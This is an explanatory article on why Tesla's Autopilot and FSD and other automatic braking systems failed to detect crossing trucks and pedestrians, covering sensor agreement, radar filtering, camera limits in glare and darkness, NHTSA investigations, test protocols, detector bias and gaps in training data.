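The Model S's camera classified objects with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles. The back of a car or truck is roughly as wide as it is tall, with wheels at the bottom corners and a pair of lights. The side of a trailer is a long, plain rectangle with a gap underneath through which the road is visible. NHTSA noted in a footnote that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in the chip's data.

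Both trailers were 53 feet (16 metres) long, according to Heavy Duty Trucking for Williston and the NTSB for Delray Beach. At 68 metres, a trailer that long spans about 13 degrees of the view, roughly nine times as much as the back of a car. That size makes the trailer hard for a person to miss, but it helps a classifier trained on the backs of vehicles much less, because size alone does not make a shape match its examples.

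According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the Williston car's AEB could also brake for an object that the camera detected in the car's path but could not classify as a vehicle. In principle, then, the trailer did not have to look like the back of a truck for the car to brake. But the radar had to detect the trailer too.

### Radar and camera had to agree

Both cars required radar and camera to agree before automatic emergency braking (AEB) would brake. This rule reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real obstacles. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle 1% of the time and misses 10% of real ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% but raises the share of missed obstacles from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

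This may be a good trade-off for rear-end collisions, because both sensors work best there and seldom miss. But a crossing trailer is hard for both sensors to recognise, and a failure by either one is enough to prevent braking.

Tesla told the NTSB that at Delray Beach the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. This account does not establish which sensor contributed more to the failure. The camera's detections may have been too intermittent to match with the radar data, or the radar may never have produced a usable detection. The NTSB's brief does not describe any independent check of Tesla's explanation.

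### Why a crossing truck can look like a road sign to radar

The software can subtract the closing speed that radar measures from the car's own speed to work out how fast an object is moving along the road. For a car travelling at 69 mph, the results look like this:

| Object straight ahead | Closing speed | Calculated speed along the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car travelling the same way at 55 mph | 14 mph | 55 mph |
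| Overhead sign | 69 mph | 0 |
| Truck crossing at right angles at 11 mph | 69 mph | 0 |

The truck is moving at 11 mph, but entirely sideways, which does not change its distance from the car, so on this measure it is as stationary as the sign. Software that discards everything with a calculated speed of zero will discard the truck along with the sign.

The match is exact only when the truck is straight ahead. When its front is still 10 metres to the side and 68 metres down the road, its movement adds about 0.7 metres per second (1.6 mph) to the closing speed. A difference that small could easily fall within the tolerance a filter needs for measurement errors. The Williston truck was turning, so it was also moving along the highway for part of the manoeuvre.

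Engineers filter out fixed objects because roads are full of them and nearly all are harmless. Fortune (2016) reported that even the bottom of a soda can may look large and dangerous to radar. Just Auto, summarising a Tesla blog post from September 2016, explains that an overhead sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips beneath it, can appear to be on a collision course with the car.

Tesla's post proposed comparing several radar snapshots, taken a tenth of a second apart, to establish whether an object was real and likely to be hit. At 69 mph the car moves about three metres between snapshots. It needs 2.2 seconds for braking, so the last 20 or so snapshots before the object would come too late for the decision to brake. At Delray Beach there was not much time to collect snapshots before braking had to begin.

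### Whether the filter acted in these crashes

Such a filter is a good general explanation of why this kind of radar handles crossing traffic poorly, but no source establishes that one discarded the truck in either crash. News reports have often overstated the evidence.

*Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash (2016)* cites an unnamed person familiar with a July 2016 briefing, in which Tesla gave Senate staff two theories of the Williston crash. Either the cameras and radar both missed the truck, or the cameras missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly as an overpass or sign. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Fatality* (2016) is more definite, reporting that Tesla later said the system had interpreted the trailer's high side as an overhead sign.

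The official reports do not confirm this. The NTSB found no record of a detection, which fits both theories, because the log would show no detection if the radar received no echo or if the software discarded one. NHTSA comes closest, noting that the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, which the trailer was not. But it does not say what the radar received that afternoon. For Delray Beach, the NTSB reports only that there was no match between the two sensors.

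### The white trailer and the bright sky

In its first public explanation, which The Daily Beast (2016) quoted on 30 June, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) and many other outlets repeated this explanation.

The explanation is physically plausible, because the sun was behind the car and a white surface in full sun has little contrast against a bright sky. The sun's position also makes glare in the lens unlikely, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Without images of the crash, nobody can measure how much contrast there was.

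However, poor contrast would explain the crash only if the system would have braked for a darker trailer, and the evidence suggests it would not have. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and the same model failed to respond effectively to crossing vehicles on NHTSA's test track. The system also failed to brake at Delray Beach, where there was no bright sky.

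The light may have contributed at Williston by preventing the camera from detecting the trailer as an unclassified object. But Tesla's statement implied that the crash resulted from an unlucky combination of trailer colour and weather, when the system had a known limitation with crossing trucks of any colour. Tesla also treated the driver's failure and the car's as alike. The NTSB found that Brown was not paying attention to the road, for reasons it could not determine, so the trailer's colour may have had nothing to do with his failure to react.

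### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA had opened its investigation, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. It covered 43,781 Model S and Model X cars and asked whether AEB or Autopilot might fail to work as designed. The agency closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect. NHTSA gave several reasons:

- AEB had performed as designed, and its abilities matched those of other manufacturers' systems. Braking for crossing vehicles was outside what anyone expected of it.
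- Autopilot required the driver's full attention. Tesla told drivers so, checked for their hands on the wheel, and had tightened the warnings after the crash.
- Tesla had considered during development that drivers might become distracted or fall asleep. NHTSA judged that the company's measures addressed the unreasonable risk from such misuse.

NHTSA also calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment was almost 40% lower after Tesla installed automated steering in the cars. The calculation included all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it is weak evidence about how safe Autopilot is in use.

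The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect. It also acknowledged that distraction of more than seven seconds, as at Williston, was uncommon but foreseeable. Under a US court decision that NHTSA cites, a risk from foreseeable misuse can count as a defect.

The first reason is persuasive for AEB on its own. A driver whose AEB ignores crossing trucks is no worse off than a driver without AEB, and NHTSA could hardly order a recall because a product lacked an ability that no competitor had. But comparing a system with its design and with the rest of the industry cannot reveal a hazard that the whole industry has left out.

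The reasoning is weaker for Autopilot, which takes over part of the driving and so changes how closely people watch the road. NHTSA relied on warnings and checks that drivers' hands were on the wheel to keep them attentive. Eight months later the NTSB judged the same checks ineffective and objected that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads with cross traffic.

### A new car and the same result

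Tesla had announced a technical fix long before Delray Beach. In July 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the company was working on using radar by itself, "decoupled from camera" (Fortune, 2016). The September update, version 8.0, gave radar a larger role. Musk was confident that it would detect anything metallic or dense and start braking, according to another Fortune report (2016).

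The cars would first collect radar data and build a list of signs and bridges that were safe to drive under. They would act on radar alone only once the data showed that false braking would be rare. Asked about Brown's crash, Musk said of the new software, "We believe it would have seen a large metal object across the road". He said it would have recognised that there was no overhead sign there and would have braked (Transport Topics, 2016).

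The 2018 Model 3 had radar and eight cameras, three of them facing forward, but Tesla told the NTSB that its AEB still needed radar and camera to agree. Tesla also said that neither AEB nor the collision warning was designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Neither Musk's statements nor the NTSB's brief explains what happened to braking on radar alone. Tesla may have limited it to other situations or never brought it to this car.

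The repetition makes a one-off sensor fault or freak lighting an unlikely explanation. The second crash involved a different car model in different light, and having more cameras was not enough to prevent it. In both cases, Tesla had not required the car to brake for crossing traffic, AEB needed agreement between two sensors, and drivers could switch on Autopilot where trucks cross.

Two crashes are not enough to establish how often Autopilot failed with crossing trucks, because nobody has published how many it encountered. They are also not enough to separate the effects of the three constant factors. Delray Beach was harder for a machine because there was much less light and much less time to react, so a system that could have handled Williston might still have failed there.

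### How current tests treat crossing vehicles

Crossing traffic is now part of at least one major test programme, run by Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, includes a test in which the car drives straight across a junction while a dummy car approaches at right angles from the left or right, and AEB has to respond. The test is worth 7.5 of the 40 points for collisions with cars and motorcycles.

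The protocol uses a grid of speeds from 20 to 80 km/h for both vehicles. In the standard version, three parked vehicles partly block the view of the approaching dummy, so in that respect the test is harder than either Florida junction. A manufacturer can no longer earn full marks with AEB that protects only against rear-end collisions.

Still, the test differs from the Florida crashes in ways that matter:

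- **Speed.** The top speed of 80 km/h is about 50 mph. From 69 mph a car needs nearly twice the distance to stop.
- **Shape.** The target is a car. It has no high, flat side with a gap underneath.
- **Surroundings.** The protocol prohibits test tracks where the car has to pass under signs, bridges or gantries. That keeps the measurements clean, but it means the test does not check whether a system can tell a trailer from a bridge.
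- **Light.** In direct sunlight, testers may not drive towards the sun or away from it, which rules out conditions like those at Williston.

A high score is therefore good evidence that a car can brake for another car at a town junction, but only weak evidence that it can brake for a trailer across a highway. Euro NCAP's representative van Ratingen told CarExpert that the programme had concentrated for 30 years on "single point" tests and needed to move away from them, because manufacturers optimise their cars for those points. The 2026 protocol adds "robustness layers", variations that make the standard scenarios more complex and are meant to encourage reliable performance on real roads.

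## Darkness, glare and dust: when cameras cannot see a person

At 68 metres, a semitrailer seen side-on spans about 13 degrees of a camera's view, while a pedestrian spans less than half a degree. Darkness, glare or dust can remove most of the little visual information the camera has about the pedestrian. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected Elaine Herzberg in the dark, although the software misinterpreted the detections. A car with only cameras may not detect a person at all in such conditions.

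### How a camera loses a pedestrian

Each pixel of a camera counts the photons that reach it during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N varies by about √N from one picture to the next. Suppose that in daylight a pixel aimed at the road collects 10,000 photons and one aimed at a pedestrian's dark coat collects 8,000. The difference of 2,000 is about twenty times the random variation. At night, with 1/400 of the light, the same pixels collect 25 and 20. The difference is now no larger than the random variation, and the camera's electronics add more noise.

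Cameras work at night because software can average over all the pixels that a person covers. But on a road lit only by the car's headlights, both the light falling on a pedestrian and the number of pixels the pedestrian covers drop with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, the camera receives a sixteenth of the light from that person, and the person stands out from the noise only a quarter as well. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture, because a car at 30 metres per second moves a metre in a thirtieth of a second.

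Glare causes the opposite problem. A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can register, and it then gives the same maximum value whatever is in front of it. Later processing cannot recover what the pixel did not record. The camera can shorten its exposure to preserve detail in bright areas, but it then collects very little light from a person in shadow.

Light from a low sun also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which spreads a haze over the whole picture. If the road has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 20, the coat is 80% darker than the road. If scattered light adds 400 to both, the coat appears only 16% darker.

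In fog and dust, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. By convention, visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the horizon. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22%. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the noise.

### What other sensors add

Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, and a thermal camera records the heat that bodies give off, but none of them works well in every condition.

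| Sensor | Darkness | Low sun | Fog or dust | Weakness with pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Noisy | Can saturate | Loses contrast | Depends on outside light |
| Lidar | Works | Some added noise | Shorter range, false points | Few points on a distant person |
| Radar | Works | Works | Works almost normally | Coarse outline, weak echo |
| Thermal camera | Works | Mostly works | Helps in thin fog, little in dense fog | Low contrast when the surroundings are as warm as a body |

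Radar works in fog because its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet, so the droplets scatter them very little. The long wavelength also makes it hard to build a small radar that can separate two objects side by side. The echo from a person standing next to a stopped car may merge with the car's echo, and software that discards stationary echoes may discard both.

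### Rimrock, November 2023

Shortly after 5 p.m. on a late November day in 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A red 2021 Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the people who had got out, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, who died at the scene. This account comes from the Arizona Department of Public Safety, through an Associated Press report carried by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. The department dates the crash to 27 November, but NHTSA gives 28 November.

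The woman was Johna Story. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes her death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation. The car was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system.

Sun glare had contributed to the first collision too. A police spokesman told the Associated Press that the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes and that officers therefore brought no charge. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, quotes him and objects that anyone who cannot see must slow down. According to the post, the state's crash record lists the driver's fault as "speed too fast for conditions".

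Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Chen (2026) reported on 27 June 2026, in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, that the case had been settled on undisclosed terms. A trial might have made the car's data public.

Without those data, it is hard to say exactly what the software missed. NHTSA's investigation documents give neither the car's speed at Rimrock nor the distance at which a camera could have picked out Story or the 4Runner. They do describe a pattern across the crashes the agency reviewed, including the one at Rimrock.

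Human supervision works best when the driver and the software fail at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100,000. Low sun dazzles the driver and the cameras at the same time, so the rate in those conditions could be many times higher.

### The system that should notice when the cameras cannot see

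NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, Krisher (2024) quoted Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety as saying that NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot had been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". In the new evaluation, NHTSA examined what the system itself could detect.

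By the time NHTSA closed this first phase on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. The closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), limits the suspected defect to FSD's degradation detection, the function meant to detect when the sensors' view is no longer good enough and to warn the driver.

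When its system misses a pedestrian, Tesla can argue that the driver was responsible. That argument is weaker when the system fails to warn that its cameras can't see well, because a driver who can see reasonably well has no other way of knowing.

Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the function did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the function detected no problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

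NHTSA does not state how many seconds of warning the drivers had, but a rough calculation shows how many they would need. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 44 metres before braking, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 60 metres. The alert therefore has to come at least 104 metres before the obstacle, or about 3.6 seconds before impact at constant speed, and earlier if the driver has been looking elsewhere.

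Besides warning the driver, a car could slow down when its cameras can see only 30 metres ahead. The highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is 46 mph, if it brakes at 7 m/s² and the brakes act at once. Slowing to that speed would protect people on the road even if the driver did nothing, but the software would have to estimate how far the cameras can see, which it failed to do correctly in these crashes.

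### Tesla's update and the three crashes out of nine

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection. It later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

This claim is weak even if it is correct. The update could have affected a crash without preventing it, because the driver would still have had to respond to the earlier alert in time. Tesla's analysis also did not find that the update would have made a difference in the other six crashes. In a companion document published the same day to open the next phase, NHTSA extended its concern to the function "both as originally deployed and later updated".

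On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a more fundamental remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Almost a year later, NHTSA noted that it did not know when Tesla had deployed this or which cars had it. The name suggests that the software works from raw pixel counts instead of a processed picture. Raw counts keep detail in very bright and very dark areas that ordinary image processing discards, so the idea could well help, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels or remove light scattered in the lens. According to Transport Topics, Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem.

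### Crashes that the count may miss

Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. If nobody has labelled a crash as involving both FSD and glare, a search for such crashes will not find it. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

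A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends a car's data to Tesla. Tesla's automated reporting then receives nothing, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, and the missing records may include some of the worst crashes.

Nobody has published how many miles Teslas drive on FSD in glare, fog or dust, so nine crashes cannot show whether the system does better or worse than human drivers in the same conditions. They show only that a function meant to give a warning repeatedly failed to do so.

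### The engineering analysis

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six incidents for examination. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between the first sign of an obstruction, the alert and the moment the system hands over control. An engineer could use the answers to repeat the stopping-distance calculation above with real figures.

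Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. With a low warning threshold, drivers get a warning on every sunny evening and learn to ignore it, but a high threshold delays or prevents the warning. NHTSA wants to know how many warnings are correct and incorrect at each setting, and what trade-offs Tesla made when it changed the software to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

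In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any study of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many unnecessary chimes, but drivers can now notice the alert only by looking at the screen, which makes an already late warning easier to miss.

The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video describing its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene, and statements like these could help explain why.

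Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA agreed to postpone eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the data on each crash, the history of software changes and the material on false braking. The memo is the latest official step on record, so the investigation has not yet established whether the cars have a defect.

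### The dispute over cameras alone

Musk's two main reasons for relying on cameras are that people drive with eyesight alone, so cars should be able to do the same with cameras, and that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

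The argument about eyesight shows only that light alone carries enough information to drive as well as a human does, if the cameras match the eye and the software matches the brain. It gives no reason to stop at human performance. At Rimrock, human drivers had crashed in the same glare minutes earlier.

The argument about radar is stronger, at least for the radar that Tesla removed, which had trouble telling bridges and signs from obstacles. A car may brake for bridges if its software gives such a radar priority over the camera, but the radar adds nothing if the camera always has priority. In clear weather, a good camera may well work better without such a radar.

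In glare, however, the camera is no longer the better sensor. A system could then give radar more weight, but it would still have to detect that the camera's view had degraded. It is also unclear whether Tesla's old radar would have saved Story, who was standing on the road near a stopped car. The 11 crashes into parked emergency vehicles that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in 2021 mostly happened in years when Teslas still had radar.

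Modern imaging radar measures height and separates neighbouring objects much better. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the journalist Fred Lambert quotes private messages in which Musk told him that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and reports that Musk did not respond to that point. According to Krisher, nearly all other companies developing automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar. This shows what most engineers in the field prefer, but not how many crashes the extra sensors prevent.

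In the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the messages and test records behind it. Lambert infers in Electrek that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That is possible, but the title is weak evidence of what the document found, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has described its contents.

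Musk has since acknowledged in a post that the cameras do not work optimally in the dark and that small animals on dark roads are particularly difficult. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reported the post in October 2026.

### How well automatic braking works at night

NHTSA's investigation mostly excludes darkness, because the agency leaves out conditions that a car can overcome by itself and considers darkness one that headlights may overcome. The best measurements in darkness are of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is fitted to many more cars than FSD is.

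Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars with and without pedestrian AEB in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). She used models on which AEB was optional, so that the cars were otherwise alike. Cars with AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year. The benefit was about as large on lit roads at night as in daylight, but she found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

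Buyers who pay for AEB may drive more carefully than other drivers, which could inflate the overall figure. This matters less for the comparison between lit and unlit roads, because the same drivers use both. Only a small share of the crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit there. The study also covers only cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years.

Track tests from the same period are consistent with this finding. The American Automobile Association tested four saloon cars in 2019 and found their pedestrian AEB ineffective at night. When IIHS introduced a rating for night-time pedestrian braking in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top score.

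In a later IIHS experiment, published in January 2025, researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road, and varied the dummy's clothing and the road lighting. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips like those worn by road workers, which make a person easier for human drivers to see, did not reliably help the Honda and the Mazda and sometimes made them perform worse. This is possibly because bright strips on a dark body do not resemble the pedestrians in the software's training data, a case of distribution shift. The Subaru's results show that carmakers could already solve the problem at this speed, at least on a test track.

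### The federal night test

In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to have AEB that brakes for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In the track tests the car must not touch the dummy, in some scenarios at speeds of up to about 40 mph. The night tests take place in almost complete darkness, with low beams and with high beams. NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

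The rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, arguing that it was not practicable with available technology. Jalopnik still gave 2029 as the rule's starting date when it reported on the upgraded Tesla investigation in 2026.

The standard addresses the gap that Cicchino found on unlit roads, but its tests would not have covered the conditions at Rimrock. They exclude fog and smoke and, like Euro NCAP's, avoid driving into a low sun. They also stay well below highway speed. A car could therefore pass every test and still fail to detect a person in glare on an interstate.

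### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Average detection rates can hide differences between groups of people. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), sorted pedestrians in a large set of US driving images by skin tone and ran standard detection software on the images. The software was roughly five percentage points more accurate for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden explained the gap.

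Later work has given less support to the finding about skin tone than to one about age. Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images. The first version of their study, in 2023, reported a gap of about 20% between adults and children and one of 7.5% between lighter and darker skin. The revised study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, again reports a gap of about 20% for children, but its headline findings no longer include a figure for skin tone. The researchers could label skin tone for only about 3,500 people, compared with some 20,000 for age group, so the skin tone estimate was always less certain.

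The result for age also has a physical explanation. A child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% as many pixels as a 1.75-metre adult at the same distance, so the software has less image data to use. Skin is only a small part of what a camera sees of a clothed person at night, and the colour of a coat probably matters more than skin tone. Both studies used research software on single camera images. A production car tracks people over many frames and may also have radar, so the gaps between groups could be smaller or larger on the road. Manufacturers do not publish detection rates by group.

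## Why rare situations are missing from training data

The pedestrian detectors that missed more children than adults had learned from labelled pictures, as the camera software in production cars does. Such software is usually best at recognising what its training pictures show most often. It may mislabel or miss an object that rarely appears in them, or that appears only in different light or surroundings.

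### How a detector learns from examples

People prepare the examples by drawing a box around each object in a picture and choosing a category for it. The detector is a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. For each example, a training program calculates a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. A common formula is −ln p, where p is that probability. The loss is 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

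The program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the average loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

Because the program minimises an average, common objects influence the weights much more than rare ones. Suppose a training set contains a million objects, 100 of which are people pushing bicycles. A network that gets all 100 wrong and everything else right is 99.99% accurate. Another network that recognises all 100 but misclassifies 200 ordinary cyclists is only 99.98% accurate, so it ranks lower by this measure.

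Developers can look for such gaps by calculating accuracy separately for each category, but this works only if the category exists. If the people who labelled the pictures marked everyone on foot as "pedestrian", the 100 people with bicycles are hidden among thousands of others.

Some failures depend on an object's surroundings rather than the object itself. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows a detector missing a person next to a light pole, and a similar miss in front of a dark vehicle. Developers would be unlikely to think of making "person next to a light pole" a separate category.

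### Why a new object gets an old label

The last step of a typical classifier turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual formula, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If an object scores 2 for vehicle, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for bicycle, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Now suppose a strange object scores −8, −9 and −10 because it resembles nothing in the training data. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so the probabilities are the same and the software again reports a vehicle with 67% confidence.

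Some detectors score each category independently, so a new object can get a low score in every category. The software normally discards boxes with low scores, because most contain only shadows or patches of road. The planner then receives no object, which can be worse than receiving one with the wrong label.

Adding a category called "other" has limited benefit, because the network has to learn this category from examples too. It covers the unusual objects that somebody has labelled, such as cones and rubbish bins. The planner also needs an assumption about how such an object will move, and Uber's software treated it as stationary.

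### When the road differs from the training data

Let P be the distribution of situations in the training data and Q the distribution on the road. A detector f receives a picture x whose correct answer is y. Its error ℓ is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The expected error is

- in training: R_P = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]
- on the road: R_Q = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Distribution shift means that the distribution of situations in the training data, P, differs from the distribution a vehicle meets on the road, Q. Training makes the expected error on P, written R_P, small. Road safety depends on the expected error on Q, written R_Q, and a small R_P does not by itself limit R_Q.

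Suppose a detector fails on every picture of a pedestrian on an unlit road and is right about everything else. If such pictures make up 0.1% of the training data, the detector's error rate on that data, R_P, is 0.1%. If they make up 20% of what the camera records on a night-time route, the same detector's error rate on that route, R_Q, is 20%.

If no situation is more than c times as common on the road as in the training data, R_Q is at most c × R_P. In the example, c is 200, so the limit is 20%, which equals the actual error. If a situation on the road never appears in the training data, c is infinite and there is no limit.

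Developers usually test a detector on pictures kept out of training. If those pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the test estimates only R_P. To estimate R_Q, developers need pictures from the roads, seasons and hours in which the car will drive, and new ones whenever the company expands to another city.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe an automated parking system whose detector becomes unreliable when light or weather differs from the training data. They propose measuring light, rain and fog while the car drives and using the measurements to calculate how far to trust the detector. The limits for such a monitor are hard to set. One pair of rules fitted to simulated drives accepts headlights of up to about 60 lux at small sun angles and rejects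 brighter ones. This probably reflects which drives were simulated, because brighter headlights should not normally make obstacles harder to see.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish the problem of training data coverage from the impossibility of foreseeing every situation, because the coverage problem is specific to learned software.

### How many hazards remain unseen

Test driving leaves gaps because a fleet can drive millions of miles without meeting every rare hazard. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It would then meet a hazard of some kind about every 10,000 miles. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, and its engineers fix the software for every kind of hazard it meets. If hazards occur randomly and independently, the fleet would still miss about 370 kinds, and a car would meet one of those about every 27,000 miles.

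Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once every 10 million miles on average, and a fleet collects training data over 10 million miles. By chance, the fleet will meet some kinds two or three times and others never. The probability of never meeting a particular kind is e⁻¹, or 36.8%, so about 368 kinds will be missing from the data. Together, these missing kinds occur about once every 27,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet one of them almost four times a day.

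| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen (expected) | Miles between encounters with an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 |
| 20 million | 135 | 74,000 |
| 50 million | 7 | 1.5 million |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 220 million |

In this example, driving more miles eventually solves the problem. Koopman explains in his slides why it may not in reality. He compares two worlds, in each of which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a company drives a billion test miles.

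In two hypothetical worlds, cars meet a surprise every 1 million miles on average, and test cars drive 1 billion miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The test cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, so the test cars meet only 1% of them. Fixing these raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

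Koopman calls the second case a heavy-tail distribution, in which very rare kinds of situation make up much of the total. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing the failures might then never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation, so that it can stay safe without recognising what is there.

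Koopman did not prove that real traffic has a heavy tail, and one of his slides has a question mark after the phrase. But a heavy tail is plausible, because ordinary features can combine in so many ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Raincoats, boots and reflections are common. If a scene has ten such features and each can take five forms, there are almost 10 million combinations. The tail is heavy only if many of these combinations cause the software to fail, and a network that has learned to recognise children in any clothes would avoid many of those failures.

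A company can estimate how often its fleet will meet new kinds of surprise without knowing how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates this rate by dividing the number of kinds met exactly once by the miles driven. In the first example, about 368 kinds appear exactly once in 10 million miles, which again gives one encounter with a new kind every 27,000 miles. In Koopman's second world, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles, which gives one every 1.01 million miles. The method works only if somebody notices every surprise and decides which ones belong to the same kind.

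### The curse of rarity

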